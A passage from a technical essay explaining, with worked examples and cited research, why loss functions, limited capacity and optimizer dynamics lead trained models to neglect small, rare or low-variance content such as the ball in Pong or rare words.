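# Why learned objectives tend to underweight what humans care about most

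## What does it mean for a learned objective to underweight something?

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to data, so a programmer doesn't have to write its rules. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to minimize the training loss, a single score for how far the model's outputs are from the data. The loss is usually an average of errors over many examples, pixels or words. This average need not weight errors by how much they matter to the people who use the model. For example, a sixth finger spoils a picture of a woman on a lawn, but a thousand misplaced blades of grass do not. Similarly, one missing "not" reverses the meaning of an otherwise perfect sentence.

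The worry that models neglect what people care about most goes back at least a decade. In the *Representation Learning* chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) warned that squared error over pixels is sensitive to a feature only if it changes the brightness of many pixels, which is a problem for a robot that has to handle small objects. Wei Dai and Gwern have raised looser versions of the worry. Wei Dai compared the botched hands in AI pictures with AI reasoning about philosophy, and Gwern remarked in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that humans appear to predict the more important pieces of text better. Testing these claims requires a definition of "underweight".

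### Loss, gradient and capacity

An autoencoder, for example, is a model that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Its loss, called reconstruction loss, measures how much the copy differs from the original. In the usual form, which MIT's *Representation Learning* course notes describe, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels, with every pixel weighted equally.

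Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated small steps. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. According to MIT's *Gradient Descent* notes, most objectives in machine learning are sums over data points, so the gradient is also a sum. Content that contributes few terms to the sum, or small ones, has little effect on how the parameters change.

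That would not matter if a model could reduce every error to zero, but models have limited parameters, code length and training time. An autoencoder whose code was as long as the image could copy the image, but a short code forces it to leave something out. *Drama* (2024), a world model (a learned simulator that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions), shows the effect of model size. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks out rows of coloured bricks, the smallest version often left the ball out of the frames it generated, while a larger version drew it most of the time. The smallest version did draw the ball in Pong, which has a ball and paddles but no bricks.

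Recent designs start from the same diagnosis. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) say that background clutter takes up representational capacity, while the content a task depends on often fills a small part of the image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) states the trade-off explicitly for a controller that works from camera images. When the model uses capacity on background, it reproduces the few regions that drive the controller less accurately. Both papers present these claims as reasons for their designs, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

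### Two sums over the same errors

Sort everything a model has to get right into kinds: sky, grass, faces, fingers. Let pᵢ be the fraction of the terms in the average that belong to kind i, and lᵢ the model's average error on that kind. The training loss is then frequency times error, added up over the kinds:

L = Σ pᵢ·lᵢ

Let wᵢ stand for human importance, meaning how much people lose when kind i is wrong or missing. Their concern is a different sum over the same errors:

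V = Σ wᵢ·lᵢ

With each set of weights scaled to add up to 1, training underweights kind i when pᵢ is small relative to wᵢ, and the ratio wᵢ/pᵢ measures by how much. The gradient of L is Σ pᵢ·∇lᵢ, where ∇lᵢ is the gradient of the error on kind i alone. So pᵢ scales each kind's contribution to the gradient, and wᵢ does not appear. The loss share pᵢ·lᵢ/L is the fraction of the total loss that comes from kind i at a given moment in training.

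V simplifies what people care about. It assumes that human loss rises in step with the error that the training loss uses, which is often untrue. A hand with a crisp sixth finger may have a lower squared error than a perfect hand that sits three pixels too far left. The problem in that case is how lᵢ measures error, so changing the weights won't fix it. The weights also vary with the person and the task. Importance also differs from salience, which is how strongly something draws attention, so a reader may spot a typo at once but miss a wrong dosage.

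### A ball in a game frame

Suppose a white ball covers 2 by 2 pixels of a black game frame that measures 84 by 84, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The ball takes up four of the frame's 7,056 pixels, or 0.057%. A model that omits the ball and gets everything else right has a squared error of 1 on those four pixels, so its mean squared error is 4/7,056, about 0.00057. A second model that draws the ball but gets every pixel's brightness wrong by the same amount e has a mean squared error of e². The two models have the same error when e = √(4/7,056) = 2/84, about 2.4% of the brightness range.

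Omitting the ball therefore adds as much to the training loss as a 2.4% error in brightness over the whole frame. If the brightness error were 3% and the model had capacity to correct only one of the two faults, correcting the brightness would lower the loss more. If the ball has half of all human importance, a modest share for a ball game, V is 0.5 for the frame without a ball and 0.00057 for the frame with the 2.4% brightness error. V thus differs by a factor of 882 between two frames that have the same L. Omitting a grey ball, which has half the contrast, adds only as much to the loss as a 1.2% brightness error. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) calls the penalty for neglecting a small but potentially important part of the scene "almost negligible".

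In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tested a Pong-playing agent on copies of the game's 84×84 frames, made by a type of autoencoder with a 100-dimensional code. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the agent averaged 14 on real frames and −8 on the copies. The researchers' explanation is that the reconstruction loss gave very little weight to the ball because it is so small. Weighting each pixel by its influence on the agent's choices raised the score to 4, and adding a penalty on copies that changed the agent's response brought it back to 14. Pong suits the argument unusually well, though. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 26 on plain copies and recovered only to 31 with both changes, so pixel weights can hardly have been the only problem there.

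Seven years later, in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze five world models and found that the ball still vanished, among other faults. They suspected that the ball supplied too little learning signal, so they added a second loss that averages the error over the ball's region alone and therefore doesn't depend on the ball's size. Even the smallest multiplier they tried for this loss, 0.01, would make the ball in the frame above count about 19 times as much as before. New agents that learned to play inside the altered models scored better for four of the five, though all of them stayed far below the maximum score of 21.

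### Rare, small, hard to predict

People who make the claim tend to conflate being small, being rare and being hard to predict, but something can have one of these properties without the others. The Pong ball is small, but it is on screen for most of the game and is not especially hard to predict, since it travels in straight lines and bounces. A pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at a phone is rare, but large enough in the driver's view. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a simulated driver among pedestrians who only ever crossed with care. When they moved it to a town where people crossed without looking, it ran them over.

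Rarity and smallness both lower pᵢ, which is the fraction of examples that contain a thing multiplied by the fraction of each of those examples that it fills. The long tail consists of the many things that each occur rarely in the training data, so each has a low pᵢ. A thing can also have a small share of the loss because leaving it out produces little error per pixel. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the example of ears, which differ little in brightness from the skin around them.

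Difficulty of prediction seems to have the opposite effect. If content is hard to predict, the model's errors on it are large, so lᵢ is high and the content may contribute a lot of loss even when it is uncommon. By that reasoning, training should favour it.

A large loss on an example leads to learning only if training can reduce that loss. Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, use this principle to choose training examples. They score each example by its reducible loss, which is its current loss minus its irreducible loss, as estimated by a second model trained on separate data. An example that the model has already learned scores low because its current loss is low. A mislabelled example has a high current loss, but the second model cannot predict the label either, so the reducible loss is small.

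Underweighting also depends on capacity. If rᵢ is the reducible part of lᵢ and cᵢ is the capacity needed to remove it, then learning content of kind i can reduce the overall loss by pᵢ·rᵢ/cᵢ per unit of capacity. The invented figures below are for a language model, whose loss is its average surprise at the next piece of text (its log-perplexity), measured here in bits per word.

| Kind of text | Frequency pᵢ | Error lᵢ | Contribution to loss | Reducible part rᵢ | Capacity cᵢ | Loss removed per unit |
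|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.949 | 2 | 1.898 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.142 |
| Random six-digit serial numbers | 0.050 | 20 | 1.000 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Warnings about drug interactions | 0.001 | 8 | 0.008 | 6 | 10 | 0.0006 |

The serial numbers account for about a third of the loss, but training can't reduce it, because no model can predict a random six-digit number with less than about 20 bits of surprise. The drug warnings are hard but learnable, with four times as much reducible loss per word as ordinary prose. But they are so rare that each unit of capacity used on them reduces the total loss roughly 240 times less than a unit used on prose. The gap would be wider if the warnings also needed more capacity than prose, as intricate material may.

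Reducible loss is harder to measure than to define. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) extended the rule to text, using a small model to estimate irreducible loss, and observed that outliers score low along with noise. This is some cause for concern, because a small model has probably not learned the long tail itself, so its estimate may not distinguish noise from a rare fact that a larger model could learn.

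### What "learned objective" refers to

So far, "learned objective" has meant the priorities that a loss gives a model. Writers on AI also use the term for a reward model, which developers fit to human judgments so that it can score another system's outputs, and for a goal that an agent has acquired through training and now pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains that the acquired goal needs separate treatment because developers cannot directly specify it, although they do control what they train for, whether they write the loss by hand or train a model to supply it. Training selects a system by its outputs, and more than one goal can produce the same outputs on the training data.

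Each sense needs different evidence. For the priorities in a loss, one can measure the error for each kind of content, change a weight, and see whether the missing content returns, as Lu and colleagues did with the ball. For a reward model, the useful test is to vary one feature of an output and compare the change in score with the change in people's ratings. In this case, pᵢ is how often that feature decided the judgments in the training set.

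An acquired goal is much harder to measure, because it is not an average of errors and has no pᵢ. The closest equivalent is how often ignoring something would have reduced the agent's reward in training. The evidence has to come from situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, and it is easy to misread. The agent that Rupprecht and colleagues trained on the submarine game Seaquest died mostly of suffocation, because it failed to surface when its oxygen ran low. It may have given oxygen too little value, or it may never have learned to read the gauge. A ball vanishing from a world model is also poor evidence about what any agent wants.

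### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong claim is that neglect is specific to what people care about. If this is true, then when two kinds of content offer the same reducible loss per unit of capacity but only one matters to people, the model will learn that one less well.

The weak claim is that a learned objective neglects whatever accounts for little of the reducible loss, and that what humans care about often falls into that category. If so, models should get plenty of unimportant content just as wrong, without anyone complaining. The weak claim still needs evidence for the word "often", because if importance and reducible loss usually went together, the Pong ball would be an unusual case.

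The importance weight wᵢ does not appear in the gradient, so the strong claim holds only if importance somehow makes content harder to learn than its frequency, its reducible loss and the capacity it requires already imply. People may also notice more errors in hands than in grass because they look at hands more closely, so a fair test has to count the errors in both.

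## Why does a model of limited capacity drop what carries little loss?

A model too small to store everything in an image could blur the whole image a little, or store some parts well and leave others out. Under squared error, leaving parts out often gives the lower loss. The argument comes from Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits a compressed copy can use if its average error has to stay below a given limit.

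### Reverse water-filling

An image can be treated as several independent components, each a quantity that differs from image to image, such as the brightness of the sky. The variance σ² of a component is its average squared distance from its mean, which is also the average squared error of a model that ignores the component and always outputs the mean. If the component follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, R bits can at best reduce this error to σ²·2^(−2R), according to TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling*. Each bit therefore cuts the error to a quarter at best.

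Lecture slides from Linköping University derive the best way to divide bits among several such components, which engineers call reverse water-filling. All the components share one level, θ, and a component of variance σ² gets

½·log₂(σ²/θ) bits if σ² > θ, and no bits otherwise.

The level θ is set so that the bits add up to the budget. Every component that gets bits has an error of θ, and every other component has an error equal to its full variance. The name comes from picturing the variances as columns standing in water of depth θ. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) describes a component whose column is under water as "too weak to be worth encoding".

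The rule holds because each bit removes three quarters of a component's remaining error. A small fraction of a bit therefore removes the most error when it goes to the component with the most error left. A component's remaining error can never exceed its variance, so a weak component gets no bits until the errors of all the stronger ones have fallen to its own variance.

An image might have four components with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, where the last is a small object that determines what the image means.

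| Budget (bits) | Level θ | Bits for each component, strongest first | Total error left | Object's share of that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 21.25 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 9.25 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3.25 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.0625 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | 25% |

With 3 bits, the copy loses a sixteenth of the variance of the strongest component, a quarter of the second, and all of the other two. The object takes its average value in every copy instead of coming out blurry. For a ball that could be anywhere in the frame, that average is a smear too faint to see.

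Splitting the same 3 bits evenly would give each component 0.75 bits, and each would lose about 35% of its variance. The object would remain in a degraded form, but the total error would be 7.5, more than twice the 3.25 that the rule achieves.

The object gets its first fraction of a bit only when the budget passes 6 bits. In general, a component of variance σ² has to wait for

Σ ½·log₂(σⱼ²/σ²) bits,

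where the sum runs over all the components j that are stronger than it. The logarithm keeps the wait for any one stronger component short. Halving the object's contrast would divide its variance by four and add one bit for each stronger component, so the threshold here would rise from 6 bits to 9. The length of the queue matters more. With a thousand components of four times its variance in front of it, the object would have to wait for a thousand bits.

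At 6 bits the object accounts for a quarter of the remaining loss, up from 1% at the start, only because the model got better at everything else. A larger model may therefore stop neglecting content that had a tiny share of the loss early on.

This calculation expresses the weak claim mathematically. It doesn't include the object's importance, though a large enough weight on the object's error would get it some of the bits. The third component also gets none of the 3 bits, and people wouldn't mind if it were the texture of a lawn.

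Engineers sometimes apply the rule on purpose. *SPECTRA* (2026) compresses the running record that a language model stores of the text it has processed. In the layer of Llama-3.1-8B that the paper plots, high-variance groups of coordinates get more bits than an equal split would give them, and low-variance groups get fewer. When the formula gives a negative number of bits, the method assigns zero and drops the coordinate. An autoencoder has no such rule written into it, so its case needs a separate argument.

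### What an autoencoder keeps

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar values, so pixels are correlated. The same images can be described with uncorrelated components, called principal components. The first is the direction in pixel space along which the images differ most. Each later one is the direction along which they differ most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance along each is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, a table of how every pair of pixels varies together. For Gaussian data, the Linköping slides apply reverse water-filling to these eigenvalues.

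In a linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, each number in the code is a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel of the copy is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. If the code has room for K numbers, the lowest squared error comes from keeping the K principal components with the largest variance and discarding the rest, which is principal component analysis (PCA). With the four components above and K = 2, the copy would reproduce the two strongest perfectly and lose the other two entirely. The small object would appear only at K = 4. Capacity here is a count of numbers instead of bits, but components enter the code in the same order.

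Image generators rely on a more elaborate design, the variational autoencoder, whose training penalizes the amount of information in the code. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, trained such models on photographs of faces and on a varied set of small photographs. With squared error over pixels, the models concentrated their information in a few coordinates of the code and left the others almost empty. The researchers then added a perceptual loss, which compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the original and the copy. With this loss, the models spread the same total amount of information more evenly over the coordinates.

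Strano and colleagues attribute the difference to reverse water-filling. A few directions hold most of the pixel variance in natural images, so encoding those directions does the most to reduce a loss that counts all pixels equally. They note that the rule is exact only for Gaussian data, quadratic losses and linear decoders. For deep networks, it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. An even spread is weak evidence that a code holds what people want, although faces in the sample copies kept their identity better as the perceptual share of the loss grew.

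### Reconstruction and recognition

This would not be a problem if the high-variance components were also the ones people need. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) tested this for recognition by examining where in an image the information that identifies its subject lies.

Their theory concerns a linear model with a single code that serves two purposes. One part of the model uses the code to predict the labels Y of a set of images X, and another part uses it to reconstruct the images:

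Loss = (error on labels) + λ·(error on pixels)

When λ is 0, the best solution is ordinary least-squares regression on the labels. As λ grows without limit, the best solution becomes PCA. If the best solution is the same for every λ, training for reconstruction does not reduce recognition performance.

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the tasks agree for a code of K numbers if and only if the K leading eigenvectors of XᵀX span the same space as those of YᵀY. XᵀX records how similar each pair of images is in its pixels, and YᵀY records how similar their labels are. So the K main ways the images differ in their pixels must also be the K main ways they differ in their labels.

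In practice, Balestriero and LeCun found that the condition never holds, so they defined a graded measure:

alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY·Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY·P‖²

Here P contains all the eigenvectors of XᵀX, Pₖ contains only the k with the largest eigenvalues, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the structure in the labels kept by a PCA code of k numbers.

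On images without backgrounds, the two tasks aligned closely even when the code was only 20% as long as the image. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. Alignment was worse for CIFAR-100 because finer distinctions need more of the code. It was worst for TinyImageNet, which has more varied photographs at a higher resolution. There, alignment rose only in proportion to the length of the code, and full alignment required a code as long as the image.

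The paper's best-known result comes from an experiment on TinyImageNet. The researchers filtered every image to keep only some of its principal components, then trained and tested a small neural network to classify the filtered images. The network reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which together held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which held only 20%. (The shares of variance add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) Someone looking at the images might well have guessed the reverse, since the top components preserve the broad areas of light and colour, while the bottom ones preserve edges and fine detail.

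The word "uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong for these numbers. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, and 45% means that the top components carry a lot of information about the subject. The experiment also shows where the information is in the images, not what a trained autoencoder discards. To study that, the researchers tracked nonlinear autoencoders during training and found that they reproduced the top components first and the bottom ones much later.

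The bottom components lost their advantage on datasets without backgrounds. When the subject is nearly the only thing that varies, it accounts for most of the pixel variance, so a model that prioritizes high-variance features keeps it. This counts against the strong claim that training specifically neglects what people care about, because the subject's identity matters just as much in a picture with a plain background, but reconstruction gives it low priority only when the background is cluttered.

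In a further experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The two autoencoders in each pair were identical, except that one was also trained to classify the images from its code. Their reconstruction losses were the same on both training and test images, but at a given reconstruction loss, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Including the information useful for classification therefore added almost no pixel error, and a developer who watched only the pixel error would not have noticed that the information was missing.

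### Changing the task with masks and noise

A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct an image that is partly hidden. This changes which components are worth storing, because the model can no longer rely on copying each region from the input. For linear models, Balestriero and LeCun calculated that masking raised their alignment measure on CIFAR-100, where it had been poor, and helped most when the code was short. The best mask size depended on the dataset. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already good, every mask larger than a single pixel reduced it.

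In the linear setting, adding Gaussian noise to the images, another common practice, provably doesn't change which K components the model keeps. Noise of strength s changes the score that ranks a component of variance v from v to v²/(v + s). Every score shrinks, but a component with more variance still scores higher than one with less. A change to the task helps only if it changes this ranking.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Balestriero co-wrote, analyses data in which some features are important and the rest are noise. If training uses unaltered images, a linear reconstruction model finds the important features only if the weakest of them has more variance than the strongest noise feature. More data does not relax this condition, whereas a model that learns from labels can overcome the noise with enough examples.

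They compared reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image without reconstructing the pixels. In their linear analysis, reconstruction works better when the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding works better when they are strong. Deep networks behaved similarly on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. When they increased the image corruption from the mildest level to the most severe, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder, a reconstruction method, fell by an average of 25.1%, while the accuracy of DINO and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods, fell by 10.5% and 12.4%.

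Joint embedding still relies on developers to decide what matters, because they choose the alterations that teach the network which differences to ignore. If they crop images at random, for example, the network learns to ignore an object's position in the frame, which would be a mistake for the ball in Pong.

### Loss as missed energy

PCA is an extreme case of a general tendency. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) wanted to make a language model forget one author without damaging the rest of its knowledge. This requires finding the author in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The usual tools for this are trained to reconstruct the activations, and the researchers suspected that such tools favour the background.

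They treat an activation as a sum of parts, one for each concept, and make two assumptions. The parts average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The reconstruction also divides into one part per concept, and the errors on different concepts are uncorrelated. Let Eⱼ be the energy of concept j, meaning the average squared size of its part, and let Cⱼ be the fraction of that energy that the reconstruction captures. Then

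reconstruction loss = Σ Eⱼ·(1 − Cⱼ).

The proof writes the squared error of the whole as the sum of the squared errors on the parts plus a cross term for each pair of concepts, which the assumptions make zero. The resulting formula has the same form as L = Σ pᵢ·lᵢ, with energy replacing frequency and the missed fraction replacing the error. If some capacity could improve the capture of either of two concepts, using it on the one with the larger product of energy and improvement reduces the loss more.

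To see how unequal the energies might be, Zehavi and colleagues measured activations in a small version of the language model Qwen. The three strongest directions in the background text had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions remaining in the text about the authors to be forgotten. At that ratio, capturing another 0.4% of the background would lower the loss more than capturing the whole target. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the researchers removed the background's strongest directions from the authors' text before measuring it. They present the proposition as motivation for their method, not as a theorem about trained models, since real concepts overlap and a trained tool's errors are not labeled by concept.

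### More capacity, better codes

All these results depend on limited capacity. With 10 bits, every component in the example gets at least one bit. Balestriero and LeCun likewise note that, in their theory, a long enough code has room for both the components useful for recognition and those that account for most of the pixel variance. The required length grows with image resolution and background complexity. By this argument, a given model will drop some content that a sufficiently larger one will keep.

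The Gaussian assumption also overstates how many bits small objects need. According to Stanford Data Compression Class' *Lossy compression theory*, a Gaussian is the worst case when only the means, variances and correlations of the data are known. A non-Gaussian component with the same variance never needs more bits for a given error, and may need far fewer.

Suppose the white ball from the earlier example, which covers 2 by 2 pixels of an 84 by 84 frame, is equally likely to be anywhere. The pixel variance it causes is then spread thinly over thousands of principal components, and a linear code needs more than 850 numbers to capture half of it. A nonlinear decoder could draw the ball perfectly from just two numbers, its row and column, which can be specified together in 13 bits.

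In the Pong experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues, the autoencoder that lost the ball was nonlinear and had a 100-dimensional code. That should be more than enough to represent two paddles, a ball and a score, so the size of the code is unlikely to explain the missing ball. More likely, training never found the two numbers needed to describe the ball, because a four-pixel object has little effect on gradient descent.

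## Why are rare and hard-to-predict things learned late?

Even when a model has enough capacity, as the Pong autoencoder probably did, gradient descent takes time to learn each kind of content, and developers stop training when their data or computing budget runs out. The finished model lacks whatever it would have learned later. Rarity is the best-understood cause of delay.

### Frequency and speed

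Suppose each kind of content i has one parameter of its own, which is a distance eᵢ from its best value, and its error lᵢ is ½·eᵢ². The slope of the total loss for that parameter is then pᵢ·eᵢ, where pᵢ is the content's frequency, so a gradient step of size α multiplies eᵢ by 1 − α·pᵢ. With α = 1, the fraction of the original error left after t steps is approximately

exp(−pᵢ·t).

| How often the content appears | Error left after 50 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
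|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 time in 100 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Content that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Larger steps speed up all learning but don't close this gap, and there is a limit to how large they can be. Using the same simple model, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that training becomes unstable when steps are larger than 1/p₁, where p₁ is the frequency of the most common kind of content. If the most common kind appears 1 time in 10, the step size α can be at most 10. At that size, the model learns the most common kind in a single step, but content that appears 1 time in 1,000 still has about 60% of its error after 50 steps.

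They also proved a version for a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The loss on class i falls in proportion to 1/(pᵢ·t), so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss.

To see whether real models behave this way, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. With plain gradient descent, the model made little or no progress on the rarest groups.

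Rare words might also be harder to learn, so the researchers created rarity artificially in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each by copying existing images and stamping a small barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent learned the original ten digits easily but made almost no progress on the barcoded half. Nobody cares about the barcodes, so this result supports the weak claim that training neglects rare content whether or not it matters.

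Rarity delays learning only when examples of the same kind resemble one another. Kunstner and colleagues note that if all examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so that learning one doesn't help with the rest, gradient descent fits rare and common classes equally fast. Common classes normally have an advantage because their many examples push the same parameters in the same direction. A rare thing that resembles common things may therefore benefit from their examples and be learned earlier than its own frequency would lead us to expect.

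### Adam and the long tail of words

Most developers train language models with optimizers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. In the simple model above, the frequency pᵢ multiplies both the gradient and its recent size, so the division cancels it out. Kunstner and colleagues proved this for sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. In their simple classifier, the loss on every class falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. When they trained GPT-2 Small with Adam, the model improved on all ten groups of words.

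Rare words matter for the average loss because together they make up much of any text. According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 32,000 words that follows this law exactly, the 100 most common words account for about 47% of the text and the other 31,900 for 53%. Learning the rarer words as a group therefore lowers the training loss a lot, though learning any one of them barely changes it.

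*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) calculates how much the tail of rare words slows training in a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. With d words in the vocabulary, the number of gradient steps needed to reduce the removable error to a fraction ε of its starting value grows like d^(1−ε). Removing half of the error therefore takes steps proportional to the square root of d, while removing 90% takes steps proportional to d^0.9. Sign descent needs steps proportional only to the square root of d even for high accuracy, which makes it about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. The formulas closely matched experiments on web text. However, sign descent would scale worse than gradient descent if word frequencies fell more steeply than Zipf's law predicts.

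*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam can also leave rare tokens (words or pieces of words) with too little probability. When a rare token appears, it produces a large gradient that should raise its probability. That gradient immediately inflates the running average that Adam divides by, which makes the upward step smaller. Until the token appears again, many small gradients push its probability down while the running average shrinks, so Adam divides these downward steps by smaller and smaller numbers.

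For a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar calculated where the probability settles under RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. As a fraction of the token's true frequency, it is approximately

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)),

where κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps that the running average covers. The token gets 77% of the correct probability when κ is 1, but only 3% when κ is 10. Smaller steps don't help, because they shrink the upward and downward pushes equally.

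Kar then trained a small language model on an artificial language of 2,048 tokens. Adam typically gave rare tokens about 7% of the correct probability when its running average covered about 20 steps, and 94% when it covered about 1,000. Plain gradient descent with momentum matched the artificial language better than any of the adaptive optimizers, the reverse of the usual result on real text. Kar doesn't know whether the bias is noticeable in large language models. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare ones, but the bias could affect a substantial part of the vocabulary during fine-tuning with small batches.

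Newer optimizers may learn common and rare classes more evenly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) concludes that Muon, a recent optimizer, learns rare classes more effectively than Adam because its updates suit the way transformers, the networks behind most language models, store associations. But according to Kar, developers usually apply Muon only to a model's hidden layers and still train the output layer, which assigns the probabilities, with a version of Adam.

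### Skills in order of use

Better optimizers can't make up for missing examples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces called quanta. One quantum might be the ability to continue a numbered list. They propose that networks learn quanta in order of how often they help with a prediction, starting with the most frequently useful.

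Their model assumes that the kth most used skill helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the reducible loss after learning n skills is the sum of the frequencies of all the skills still missing, multiplied by that amount. For large n, this sum is proportional to

n^(−α).

The formula could explain scaling laws, the regular fall in average loss as models and datasets grow. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn ten times as many skills. But if every skill needs the same number of examples, learning ten times as many skills takes 10^(α+1) times as much data, because the later skills are rarer.

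Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of the Pythia language models fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. If α in the formula has that value, a model with half as many skills as another has only about 6% more reducible loss, so a developer comparing their losses could mistake them for nearly equal models.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. All the subtasks were equally complicated, but the most common appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly after a long period without progress, roughly in order from most to least common. They were trained with Adam, so its correction for rarity did not remove this order.

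Real language fits the theory less well. In the Pythia models, the loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most words improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, although they acknowledge that learning may not be discrete at all.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than a hundred training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a short interval and then levelled off again. It fell at about the same time in runs that started from different random parameters, which suggests that the text determines the timing more than chance does. Tokens were learned in an order that agreed with older rules of thumb about difficulty, including token frequency.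 Because of the plateaus, a flat loss on some kind of content is poor evidence that the model can't learn it.

Developers can change when a model learns something by changing its training data. Wang and colleagues estimated when a small model would learn each token, then gave more weight to passages with many tokens it was expected to learn in the next stretch of training. Validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, fell 11% faster. This method favours what the model is ready to learn, which may not be what people most want it to know.

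Rare content can even help a model acquire a general ability. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cites earlier findings that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text at hand, emerges best when the training data contains many rare tokens that occur in bursts. This is probably because a model may not have memorized a rare name, so it does better if it learns to use information about that name from earlier in the document.

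### Rare features in an average

A model can have a low average error and still have learned rare features badly. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, studied this in sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. They generated artificial data from 32 known features, with three active in each sample, and varied how unequal the features' frequencies were.

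Because they knew the true features, they could define an error measure that doesn't depend on how often each feature occurs. For each feature, they took the samples in which it was active, computed the squared error between its reconstructed and true contributions, and divided that by the average squared size of the true contribution. They then averaged the results over all features with equal weight.

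Suppose a feature of typical size appears in 1 of every 1,000 samples and the autoencoder misses it completely. The ordinary squared error rises by about 0.03% of the data's total energy, while the frequency-independent measure rises by 1/32, or about 3%. In the experiments, the frequency-independent measure was a much better guide than squared error to how well different autoencoders had recovered the true features. But researchers can't compute this measure for a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

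### Averages of possible outcomes

Some content stays vague no matter how often it appears, because the model can't predict which of several outcomes will happen. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the four-pixel white ball is equally likely to appear next in any of k separate places in its black frame. The model can leave the ball out, draw it sharply in one place, or draw it in all k places at 1/k of its brightness. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over all pixels.

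| Possible places | No ball | One sharp ball | A faint ball in every place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
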